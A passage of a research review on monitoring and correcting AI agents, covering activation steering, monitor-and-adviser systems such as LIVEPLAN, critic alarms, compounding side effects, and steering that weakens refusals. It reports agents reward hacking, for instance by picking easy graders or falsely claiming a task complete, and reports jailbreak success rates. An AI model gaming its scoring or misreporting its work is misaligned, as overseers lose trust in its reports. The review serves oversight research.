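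| Condition, 103 tasks | Cheating | Legitimate solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| Prefill only | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Full sequence | 1.0% | 13.5% |

Prefill steering reduced the number of tasks with cheating from about eight to four, and full steering reduced it to one. The number solved legitimately fell from about 24 to 13 with prefill steering and 14 with full steering. With both timings, legitimate solutions therefore fell by more than cheating did.

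The order was reversed on the tasks where the model was most prone to cheat. With prefill steering, the model never cheated but legitimately solved only 31.3% of tasks. With full steering, it cheated on 6.3% and legitimately solved 50%. These percentages are consistent with a subset of just 16 tasks. If so, the two timings differ by one case of cheating and three legitimate solutions.

The thesis concludes that steering during prefill is enough and that the model largely commits to cheating while it reads. Its results on the full set don't strongly support this, because continuing to steer during decoding reduced cheating further. Neither condition steered only during decoding, so the results can't show whether that would have worked alone. Yap tried decoding-only steering in the Qwen 3.5 agent study and found no measurable effect at the strengths tested.

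### Reading a state without controlling it

TACT and the Activation Steering Adapter both read a state from the activations and then steer them along a related direction. Liu and Sreedhar found with a reasoning model that reading and steering don't always work together, so one can succeed where the other fails.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, trained probes on coding agents' activations from about 22,700 runs by two models, with a median of 52 steps. The probes could detect whether the current code passed its tests (AUC up to 0.83) and predict the state of the code about 25 steps ahead better than chance. The second result is less surprising given that the median run had only two edits and the code often stays the same for many steps. Such predictions could still help an operator decide when to intervene. They might need to be combined with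 information about the environment, because *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* concludes that activations alone are not enough to deal with agents that exploit flaws in how a task is scored.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both reading and control in one model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. At each step, it saw the whole grid, reasoned for a median of about 1,500 tokens and moved in one of four directions. In three cases, the model could correctly report that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway.

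The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. A probe on the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens predicted how decided the model was. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. The researchers then tried to change the move by editing the activations of the same 12 tokens or by adding text.

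| Intervention | Intended move produced |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of equal size | 3.6% |
| Replace a few dimensions with those from another decision | 0% |
| Replace all 12 tokens' activations | 20.8% |
| Add a sentence naming the move as correct | 62.5–100% |

Replacing the activations of all 12 tokens changed the move in 25.0% of cases, but only 20.8% changed to the move the researchers intended, and that is the figure to compare with 3.6%. Both percentages could come from a sample as small as 24 pairs. The added sentence worked least often when the model's confidence in its choice was already at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of cases.

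The targeted direction therefore did no better than chance, even though the model's state was easy to read at that location. One reason may be that the probe measured how settled the model's decision was, while the edits were meant to change the decision itself. A signal can show that a decision has formed without being what later layers use to carry it out.

Timing may also have played a part. In half of the decisions, the preferred move no longer changed after the midpoint of the reasoning. An edit to the last 12 tokens leaves hundreds of earlier ones that still support the old choice, and later tokens can attend to them. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the added sentence came just as late and usually worked. The sentence had the advantage of passing through every layer and naming the move explicitly.

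Other studies show that steering can change an agent's decisions. Esakkiraja and colleagues reversed many of Qwen3-4B's tool decisions, but they steered throughout the prompt and all of the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues stress that their result applies only to the edits they tried, and that they had no direction already known to work on their model to compare against. Still, before steering an agent with a direction, an operator should check that it changes the agent's actions more than a random direction of the same size.

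### Which timings have been compared

| Choice of timing | Direct comparison |
|---|---|
| Prefill only or the full sequence | Yes, in the shortcuts thesis and by Yap |
| Decoding only or other phases | Only by Yap, in runs of up to five steps |
| One setting per task or a new one at each step | By Luan and colleagues, but only the second method used hints |
| Last prompt token or another position | No, assumed by Wang and colleagues |
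| Every written token or a selection | No, assumed by Zhao and colleagues |
| Reasoning or the tool call that follows it | No |

The last of these choices matters most for an agent whose commands must parse. In the 40-step example, suppose 250 of the 300 tokens written in each step are reasoning and 50 are the tool call. Steering only the reasoning would leave the call's tokens unsteered while still influencing which call the agent makes. Software can easily detect where a call begins, so this rule needs no probe. It might avoid much of the damage to tool names and formatting, unless the altered reasoning itself causes that damage.

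## Text corrections between an agent's steps

Operators can also correct an agent by adding a written message between a tool result and the agent's next decision. Researchers have tried four main schedules. In the first, an adviser model reads a finished run and writes a new plan, and the agent starts again with it. In the second, the software repeats the original plan or goal at fixed intervals. In the third, the adviser reviews the run every few steps and suggests what to do next. In the fourth, a monitor watches the run and calls the adviser only when it detects a problem.

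With the fourth schedule, a coding agent built on DeepSeek-V3 solved 34% of a set of difficult tasks, up from 22% unaided. But another study found that warnings from an accurate monitor could cut an agent's success rate by more than 25 percentage points. Whether intervening helps depends largely on how many otherwise successful runs it causes to fail. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents whose unaided runs average 16 to 75 steps, and from question-answering agents limited to 15 actions.

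### Repeating the plan or the goal

Sending reminders at fixed intervals is the simplest schedule because nobody has to judge how the run is going. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in SWE-agent, open-source software that runs a language model as a coding agent. SWE-agent's system prompt contains a four-part plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The researchers repeated this plan every five steps on 497 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All four models tested (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) solved more tasks with the reminders. The benefit remained among tasks that had the same outcome in three runs without reminders.

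The reason the reminders helped is less clear. They made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely, but the other three models followed it about as closely as before. Liu and colleagues think the reminders stopped agents from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated directories. They did not test a neutral message at the same intervals, so the interruption itself might explain some of the gain. In the same study, agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan, and repeating an incomplete plan could make their results worse.

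In τ-bench conversations, Dongre and colleagues restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7 to models playing customers. Averaged over all turns, divergence from GPT-4.1 fell by 7% for Llama 3.1 8B, 6% for Qwen2 7B and 12% for Llama 3.1 70B, though it sometimes rose again in later turns. An AI judge's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. With reminders, the estimated level at which divergence settles fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model.

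Newer agents may need reminders less. In *3D GameDev Arena* (November 2026), coding agents built browser games in runs of about a thousand model calls, with several rounds of compaction. They scored between 96% and 100% for staying on the assigned goal, and at least 94% on the largest tasks. This test differs from the trading simulations, where pressure towards a rival goal caused much of the drift.

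### How LIVEPLAN decides when to intervene

In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) added a monitor and an adviser to SWE-agent. Their system, LIVEPLAN, uses fixed rules to decide whether something is wrong and a language model only to advise on what to do next. They separated the two jobs because a model that does both tends to find a problem even when the run is going well.

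The monitor checks each of the agent's proposed actions before the software executes it. It keeps a graph of the agent's thoughts and actions, in which repetition shows up as a loop. It also keeps a list of each step's phase (navigation, reproduction, patching or validation). It provisionally adds the proposed action to both records, then applies its rules.

| Problem | What the monitor looks for | Response |
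|---|---|---|
| Skipped phase | Editing before locating the bug, finishing without a patch, or submitting before validating it | Block the action and add advice |
| Going in circles | Repeated loops of the same thoughts or actions | Block the action and add advice |
| Stagnation | More than seven steps in a row in one phase | Execute the action and add advice |
| Repeated action | A return to an earlier action, such as viewing the same code again | Execute the action and add advice |

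When the software blocks an action, the agent receives advice instead of a result and has to propose another action. After five blocks in a row, the software lets the next action through so that the run doesn't stall. The software doesn't block actions for stagnation, because some bugs require a lot of reading. The researchers based the seven-step limit on unaided runs, in which the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps when the agent succeeded and 7.6 when it failed. These averages are close, so the rule probably flags many runs that are going well.

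LIVEPLAN adds a message every time a rule applies, but it calls the adviser model at most once every five steps. If a rule applies sooner than that, LIVEPLAN uses a prewritten message. For example, it tells an agent that has been reading code for a long time to focus on relevant files, write a test or start editing. The adviser receives the task description, the steps since the last alert, the latest advice and the prewritten message. It recommends only the next step, so a mistake does less damage than one in a plan for the whole run.

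In one run, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete patch and then got stuck on test scripts that wouldn't work. The monitor flagged the long validation phase at step 22. The adviser recommended leaving the tests and changing the core logic, and the agent submitted a correct patch at step 33. In the unaided run of the same task, the agent kept struggling with its tests and failed at step 55.

### Results on SWE-bench Pro

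Liu and colleagues compared several schedules for giving agents advice on about 265 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark than SWE-bench Verified. A stronger model advised each agent. GPT-5.2-Codex advised the agents built on DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and MiniMax-M3 advised the one built on MiniMax-M2.5. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. The comparison did not include plain reminders.

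| Schedule | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 21.8% ($0.05) | 13.2% ($0.78) | 52.5% ($0.24) |
| New plan before a rerun | 18.8% ($0.23) | 18.2% ($1.16) | 50.4% ($0.34) |
| Prewritten message when the monitor detects a problem | 25.0% ($0.11) | 18.9% ($0.98) | 54.2% ($0.23) |
| Advice every five steps | 28.8% ($0.12) | 26.1% ($0.84) | 54.5% ($0.32) |
| Advice when the monitor detects a problem (LIVEPLAN) | 34.1% ($0.15) | 28.4% ($1.04) | 58.0% ($0.24) |

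LIVEPLAN solved the most tasks with each of the three models. On SWE-bench Verified, where the researchers compared it only with unaided agents, it gained 5 to 11 percentage points. The adviser cost 1 to 6 cents per task. With DeepSeek-V3, most of the remaining extra cost came from longer runs. These grew from 16 steps to 30 on average, partly because the monitor discouraged the agent from skipping validation. With Gemini, runs shrank from 75 steps to 47.

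LIVEPLAN calls the adviser only when there is a problem, but it still did so at least once in 83% to 94% of runs. It averaged 1.5 to 3.0 calls per run, compared with 3.3 to 7.4 when advice came every five steps.

The new plans came from a method called SAGE, in which the adviser reads an unaided run without knowing whether it succeeded. These plans lowered the success rate for two of the three models. Gemini had solved one task unaided, but the new plan for that task named a file that didn't exist. With the plan, it spent its first ten steps looking for the file and finished without a patch.

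Advice at fixed intervals worked better but could come too late. In one run, the adviser told DeepSeek-V3 after step 5 to keep exploring the code. At step 10, the agent viewed the exact location of the bug, but the adviser wrongly concluded that it hadn't found the bug and told it to keep looking. The agent explored for five more steps before the adviser had a chance to correct this mistake. After step 15, the adviser suggested a patch, but the agent had already decided to submit, and the task remained unsolved.

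Luck also affects these results. Two unaided runs with the same model had different outcomes on 12% to 20% of the tasks. Without those tasks, LIVEPLAN's lead over the unaided agent falls from 12.3 to 7.2 points for DeepSeek-V3, from 15.2 to 9.9 for Gemini and from 5.5 to 3.4 for MiniMax. Some decrease is expected because the excluded tasks are borderline, and a little help is most likely to change the outcome on such tasks.

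### An accurate alarm that did harm

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic model with 0.6 billion parameters to predict whether an agent's run would fail. The critic had an AUC of 0.94 on new tasks. The agents worked on questions that require combining several facts (HotPotQA), general assistant tasks (GAIA) and simulated household tasks (ALFWorld).

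The software intervened when the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%. It either undid the latest action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning that it might lead to failure. It could intervene up to three times per run. The researchers tested both responses with the critic's original probabilities and with recalibrated ones, making four versions. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over two or three runs of each benchmark.

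| Benchmark | Agent's model | Unaided | Range over the four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
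| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, the best version only tied with the unaided agent. The only clear improvement was with Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, where the unaided agent nearly always failed.

A high AUC didn't prevent this harm because AUC measures how well the critic ranks runs, not how often it interrupts good ones. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen3-8B answered 58 correctly unaided, yet 78 of the runs with the critic reached the limit of three interventions. The critic's timing was also little better than random. The success rate on HotPotQA was 51% with the critic at its usual threshold, 49% with equally frequent interventions at random steps, and 57% unaided. A larger critic with 14 billion parameters was no more accurate.

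Early interventions did the most damage. Vasudev and colleagues traced every loss they observed to an intervention in the first two steps, on a task that the agent would otherwise have solved almost immediately. In one case, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent immediately identified Laurie Metcalf, but an intervention made it search instead of answering. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

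The researchers therefore recommend leaving the first two steps alone, but waiting longer has drawbacks on difficult tasks. Allowing interventions only after step 5 raised Qwen3-8B's HotPotQA score with the critic from 51% to 53%, still below the 57% it scored unaided. On ALFWorld, the agent scored 4.3% or 5.8% with late interventions, no better than it did unaided, so the gain there depended on intervening early.

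### The break-even rule

Whether an intervention helps overall depends on what it does to failing and successful runs. Suppose an unaided agent fails a share p of its tasks. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes. The disruption rate d is the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d

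This is positive when p·r > (1 − p)·d. Adding p·d to both sides gives p·(r + d) > d, so the intervention helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

Qwen3-8B provides an example on each side of this threshold. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the intervention recovered 7 of the agent's 42 failures and disrupted 11 of its 58 successes. The recovery rate r was therefore about 17% and the disruption rate d about 19%, which gives a threshold of 53%. The agent failed only 42% of the time, so the intervention led to a net loss of four correct answers.

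In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time. The intervention rescued about 12% of failures (r) and spoiled about 56% of successes (d), which gives a threshold failure rate of 82%. It still helped because there were so few successes to spoil. The formula gives 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, a gain of 4.5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points.

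Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial of 50 to 100 tasks before switching on any such system. Estimates from a trial this small will be rough. For example, if an agent succeeds on 11% of 50 tasks, the operator has only five or six successes from which to estimate d, unless they repeat the trial.

The rates also need to come from the kind of task the agent will do. For GLM-4.7 on ALFWorld, the researchers give a threshold of 74%, below the agent's failure rate of 85%, but they don't show the rates behind it. Their combined rates for GLM-4.7 on the other two benchmarks are 25% for recovery and 15% for disruption, which would put the threshold at 37%. Based on these rates, the intervention should add about 11 points on GAIA, where GLM-4.7 fails 66% of the time, but every version of the intervention lowered its score there.

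The formula also shows that even a perfect alarm would achieve little. If the software intervened only in runs that were going to fail, d would be zero and the gain would be p·r, which the researchers estimate at 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would gain 7 to 11 points, but this requires a reliable way to tell which result is better, and it doesn't suit tasks with actions that can't be undone.

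### Why the two studies reached different results

Liu and colleagues counted the tasks that each schedule gained and lost compared with an unaided run. Dividing the gains by the approximate number of unaided failures gives a rough recovery rate, and dividing the losses by the approximate number of unaided successes gives a rough disruption rate. These two rates determine the break-even failure rate. Each cell shows tasks gained, tasks lost and the break-even rate.

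| Schedule | DeepSeek-V3 (fails 78%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (fails 87%) | MiniMax-M2.5 (fails 48%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plan before a rerun | +19, −26 (83%) | +28, −12 (74%) | +16, −22 (55%) |
| Prewritten message on detection | +25, −16 (70%) | +28, −13 (75%) | +15, −15 (47%) |
| Advice every five steps | +35, −16 (62%) | +42, −11 (63%) | +22, −17 (41%) |
| LIVEPLAN | +33, −2 (18%) | +38, −2 (26%) | +21, −7 (23%) |

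LIVEPLAN did better overall than advice every five steps because it disrupted far fewer runs, though it recovered slightly fewer. With DeepSeek-V3, LIVEPLAN had a recovery rate of 16% and a disruption rate of 4%, compared with 17% and 28% for advice every five steps.

These counts include tasks whose outcome would have changed anyway. About 16% of tasks had different outcomes in two unaided DeepSeek-V3 runs. If those changes were split evenly between gains and losses, chance alone would account for about 20 losses, more than either schedule had. So the 16 losses under fixed-interval advice don't prove that the advice did harm. LIVEPLAN's two losses are unusually few, perhaps because blocking hasty submissions made the agent more consistent.

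The baseline failure rate explains why the new plans helped Gemini, which had few successes to lose, and hurt the other two models. But it can't explain the whole difference between the studies. LIVEPLAN helped MiniMax-M2.5, which failed 48% of the time, while the critic's interventions hurt Qwen3-8B on GAIA, where it failed 81% of the time.

The critic triggers a correction when it predicts that a run will fail, and it often does so in the first two steps. LIVEPLAN's rules trigger one when the agent's behaviour shows a specific problem, and most of them need several steps of history.

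**Advice.** LIVEPLAN's adviser names a next step, whereas the critic's standard warning is only an instruction to reconsider. A more detailed warning doesn't always help. When the agent's own model wrote a tailored explanation of the warning, Qwen3-8B's score on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Both models still scored lower than they did unaided.

LIVEPLAN's adviser was always stronger than the agent, so it could suggest things the agent might not have worked out itself. Liu and colleagues consider a stronger adviser necessary, but they did not test a weaker one.

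The monitor and the adviser seem to work best together. Replacing the adviser with prewritten messages lost 16 DeepSeek-V3 tasks, and so did replacing the monitor with a fixed schedule. Removing the monitor also removed its power to block actions, so that second comparison can't separate the effect of better timing from the effect of the blocks.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* gives more direct evidence that the quality of advice matters. Qwen3-8B advised a search agent built on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B about once per task. Without advice, the agent averaged 42.7 on seven question-answering benchmarks. Advice raised that score by 1.8 points before Qwen3-8B was trained with reinforcement learning, and by 6.7 points after. The training compared runs continued from the same point with and without advice, so the adviser learned to recognise when advice would change the result,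 whereas the critic predicts whether the run will fail.

Training the adviser also changed the effect of frequent advice. In a system of five cooperating agents, advice from an untrained adviser lowered the average score by 1.0 point when given on about a quarter of the turns and by 7.1 points when given at every handoff. With the trained adviser, the same two schedules raised the score by 3.9 and 5.3 points. Frequent intervention is therefore harmful mainly when the advice is poor.

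Even good advice can fail if the agent doesn't follow it. Liu and colleagues examined the tasks that LIVEPLAN lost and found that the advice was usually correct. In one case, the adviser identified all five parts of the fix at step 14, but MiniMax-M2.5 later undid one of them and submitted an incomplete patch. Vasudev and colleagues likewise conclude that the main limit is the agent's ability to use a correction partway through a run.

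### Reading reward-hacking alarms in context

A monitor can also look for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* tested whether activations alone can give a useful warning. The researchers modified ALFWorld so that agents could cheat, for example by choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming that the task was complete. They fine-tuned models on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. A classifier scored the models' activations from 0 to 1 for signs of reward hacking.

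A Qwen model trained only on reward-hacking examples had the most suspicious activations, with an average score of 0.97, but cheated in just 1.9% of its actions. A model trained on an even mixture scored 0.89 and cheated in 45%. A high score therefore indicates a tendency to cheat, but whether the agent acts on it depends on other factors, including whether its environment makes cheating possible.

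The researchers also tried to predict the agent's next action. For bad actions in general, including invalid moves, the AUC was 0.57 with activations alone and 0.67 when the monitor also used the model's uncertainty and information about its situation, such as the step number and the previous action. The extra information did not help predict cheating, for which the AUC was 0.77 with activations alone and 0.76 with the full set.

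Flagging the riskiest 20% of steps by activations alone would catch 68% of the cheating. But cheating followed only 2.5% of steps, so more than 90% of the flagged steps would be false alarms. If every alarm interrupted the agent, each false alarm could disrupt its work. An operator could interrupt less often by acting on an alarm only when a way to cheat is available, or when the agent proposes an action that would use it.

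## Side effects that build up over a run

Slight harm from an intervention at one step of a run can persist and grow in later steps through the key-value cache, the text in the context or the environment. Suppose steering makes a coding agent misread an error message at step 8 and edit the wrong file. The cache may then hold altered entries for the tokens the agent wrote. The agent's mistaken explanation stays in the context, where the model reads it again at every later step, and the file now contains an edit it shouldn't have.

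The studies of steering used open-weight models with 3 to 35 billion parameters, mostly in single replies and in conversations of up to 20 turns. The evidence on damaged environments comes from full coding runs in which nobody steered the agents.

### What removes a disturbance

| Where it persists | What removes it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Altered keys and values in the cache | Recomputing the cache from the plain text without steering | The words the agent wrote |
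| Text in the context | Deleting or correcting the text, then recomputing the cache for everything after it | Changes to files |
| Files and other parts of the environment | Restoring a snapshot from before the change | The agent's own account of the change, and anything already sent elsewhere |

Repairing one place leaves the others unchanged. If software restores the files but keeps the conversation, the agent still reads that it made the edit and may rely on it. A full rollback to step 7 would restore the files, the history and the cache together, but it would also discard any good work done since and couldn't recall a sent email. Compaction also removes altered cache entries, but the summary may preserve a mistaken conclusion.

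Belitsky and colleagues warn that the effect of steering can also grow from one token to the next, because each new token attends to earlier steered tokens and is then steered itself.

### Small risks over many steps

If each step has an independent 1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful step in a 40-step run is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 33%. The expected number of harmful steps in such a run is only 0.4, and most affected runs would have just one. In a run of 185 steps, the chance of at least one harmful step is 84%.

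The outcome is worse when one error makes later errors more likely, as in the running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues. In the extreme case, every step after the first error also goes wrong. The chance of at least one error is still 33%, but the expected number of bad steps rises from 0.4 to 7.2. In a run twice as long, at 80 steps, the expected number is about 25, compared with 0.8 if errors are independent.

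Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on this kind of growth. In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions, for example in a racing game. If the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε, then over T steps

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T<sup>2</sup>·ε

J is the expected total cost, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Roughly, the learner has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. With T = 40 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost is at most 16.

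This is a worst case, though some problems do show quadratic growth. The bound uses an ε measured only in situations the expert would reach, and it assumes nothing about how the learner behaves after a mistake, so it must cover a learner that never recovers.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a smaller limit, u·T·ε, under stronger assumptions. Here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If u were 3, the limit in the example would be 1.2.

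We can treat the unsteered agent as the expert, even though the steered agent isn't imitating it, and ε as the chance that steering spoils an action. Most tests of side effects use fresh prompts, which resemble situations the unsteered agent would reach, so a low error rate on them doesn't rule out quadratic growth. To rule it out, researchers would need to measure errors during the steered agent's own runs and show that an unsteered agent could easily repair them.

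### Steered conversations over 20 turns

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tracked side effects over conversations with Qwen3-8B. The model was steered towards subjects such as islands or mathematics in 30 conversations per method, with up to 300 tokens per reply. The cache carried over from turn to turn. The table shows the percentage of replies that an AI judge rated at least partly fluent or on the subject, averaged over the first three and last three turns.

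| Method | Fluent | On the subject | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 65 → 13 | 51 → 50 | 36 → 10 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 98 → 83 | 95 → 98 | 93 → 80 |
| Written instruction | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 | 91 → 71 |

Contrastive covariance steering, the researchers' own method, removes parts of the vector that reflect variation shared with other subjects, such as writing style. With the ordinary vector, the side effect grew but the intended effect did not. Replies got stuck repeating themselves, as they also did in the honesty and compassion tests of constant steering. The researchers chose the steering strengths based on the first turn, so weaker steering might have kept the text fluent for longer.

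The model was working from both altered cache entries and its own repetitive text, so the experiment can't show which caused the damage. Vitenko checked steered mathematics answers and found that altered cache entries barely changed later predictions. But the steering in that check applied only to paragraph breaks, while Xenos and colleagues steered every generated token.

### Attention drawn away from needed text

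Steering can also make a model overlook information in its context. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this in query-space steering, which adds a vector r to the attention query q instead of to the whole activation. For an earlier token j with key k<sub>j</sub>, the attention score changes by

α·(r·k<sub>j</sub>)/√d

The attention weights shift because r matches some keys better than others, so the tokens' scores change by different amounts. If every score changed by the same amount, the weights would stay the same.

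In ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a typical attention head's attention. Steering often moved attention from these "focus" tokens to the rest, and stronger steering moved more of it. In one arithmetic problem, a model steered towards power-seeking wrote that the price of a pizza was missing, although the prompt stated it.

SKOP, the researchers' correction, compares the keys of focus tokens with those of other tokens. In the 20% of heads most at risk, it then removes the components of the steering vector that would most change the balance between the two groups. On Llama 3.1 8B, query steering cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 75.2% to 22.5%, while the corrected version kept it at 66.6% with nearly the same intended effect. These results are for the steering strengths that produced the strongest intended effect, so milder steering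 would probably have done less damage. Removing all changes in attention also removed most of the intended effect.

The harm grew with context length. In another test, the model had to find facts hidden in long texts while steering pushed it to put its answer in quotation marks.

| Measure (%) | 1K tokens | 4K tokens | 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found, no steering | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
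| Facts found, query steering | 99.5 | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Facts found, SKOP | 99.8 | 95.0 | 88.2 |
| Quotation marks used, query steering | 88.5 | 65.5 | 36.4 |
| Quotation marks used, SKOP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 71.6 |

Context length might affect how much steering shifts attention. Suppose steering doubles the weight of every token outside the focus set before the weights are scaled to sum to one. If the focus tokens had 80% of the attention, steering lowers their share to 67%. If a longer context had already reduced their share to 50%, steering lowers it to 33%.

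An agent's context grows with every tool result, so this harm could increase during a run even at a constant steering strength. The median coding step in the *TraceLab* sessions had about 119,000 tokens in the cache, seven times the longest context in the long-context steering test. That test covered only one model and one formatting task. Luo and colleagues also caution that their analysis doesn't directly apply to steering whole activations, which changes keys, values and other computations as well as queries.

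The cache doesn't store queries, so turning off query steering immediately stops its direct effect on attention. Indirect effects can persist because the altered attention output changes the keys and values that later layers add to the cache.

### Spill-over between agent traits

All five of Yap's trait vectors for Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B mainly made the agent act without asking the user, and this side effect could be larger than the intended effect. For example, applying the persistence vector to every token at α = 2 raised the autonomy score by 1.29 standard deviations but lowered the persistence score by 0.52.

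Part of this is an artefact of the autonomy score, which rewards any run without questions. The persistence vector mostly suppressed questions and did not replace them with other actions. But the vectors for autonomy, tool use and deference also clearly increased other tool calls.

An operator could not have found the problem by comparing the vectors, because they were almost perpendicular. Their highest cosine similarity was 0.086, where 1 means the same direction. Most of the vectors act at different layers, which makes this comparison hard to interpret, but the tool-use and risk-taking vectors share a layer and had a similarity of only −0.065. An operator therefore has to test how a vector affects behaviours other than its target.

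The autonomy vector raised the share of the agent's tool calls that ran code from 0% to 48%, while the tool-use vector mostly produced web searches. This difference affects later steps because code can change files, while a needless search adds text to the context. Yap's runs had at most five steps, too few to show whether such changes accumulate.

### Weaker refusals

Steering towards an apparently harmless trait can also weaken a model's safety training. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests. They steered the models towards traits such as openness or self-awareness, with and without simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Depending on the trait and model, steering raised the share of successful attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered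 it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually below 15 points.

A vector's alignment with the model's refusal direction predicted the direction of the effect better than the trait's name, which was a poor guide. The refusal direction is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. For one type of jailbreak, alignment with it explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in every model except the smallest.

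Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models on corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, and looked for a way to remove the harmful component of the steering vector. Their method searches for a single direction whose removal restores refusals, keeps the intended effect and avoids extra refusals of harmless requests. The table shows average attack success rates in percent.

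| Model | No steering | Ordinary steering | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction helped only a little on two of the models, so a vector that looks safe by that measure could still do harm. The learned correction worked much better, which suggests that steering does not have to weaken refusals.

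Each web page or file an agent reads during a run is another chance for a harmful instruction to reach it. If ten such instructions each had an independent 1.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 14%. At 12.5% each, it would be 74%. Assuming independence is unrealistic, and both rates come from single replies to users' requests, so the calculation shows only how quickly a difference between rates could grow over a run.

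*Steering Externalities* (2026) proposes that even steering for compliance or valid JSON output weakens safety by making a refusal less likely in the first few tokens of a reply. If so, leaving those tokens unsteered might help, but only if the prompt is also unsteered, since steering the prompt can change them too. The audit by Li, Fastowski and colleagues can't settle this because it describes the steered tokens as the prompt tokens in one place and as the tokens after the prompt in another.

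### Inherited mistakes in files

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a coding agent starts from another agent's flawed work. They collected 198 final states from attempts that the earlier agent had submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. A new agent then received the original request and the altered files or machine, but no conversation text or cache entries from the earlier attempt and no sign that it had failed. The study therefore tests the effect of the environment alone.

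On DeepSWE benchmark tasks, success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than with a clean start on the same tasks. The last column shows how often a failed attempt ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start.

| Agent's model | Clean start | Inherited work | Same tests still failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |
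| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |

On Terminal-Bench, scores fell by 20.6 to 34.9 points. The inherited work was often nearly right, and the median DeepSWE state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. The agents could usually have fixed the rest, since they passed 73% to 88% of the initially failing tests when they started from clean code.

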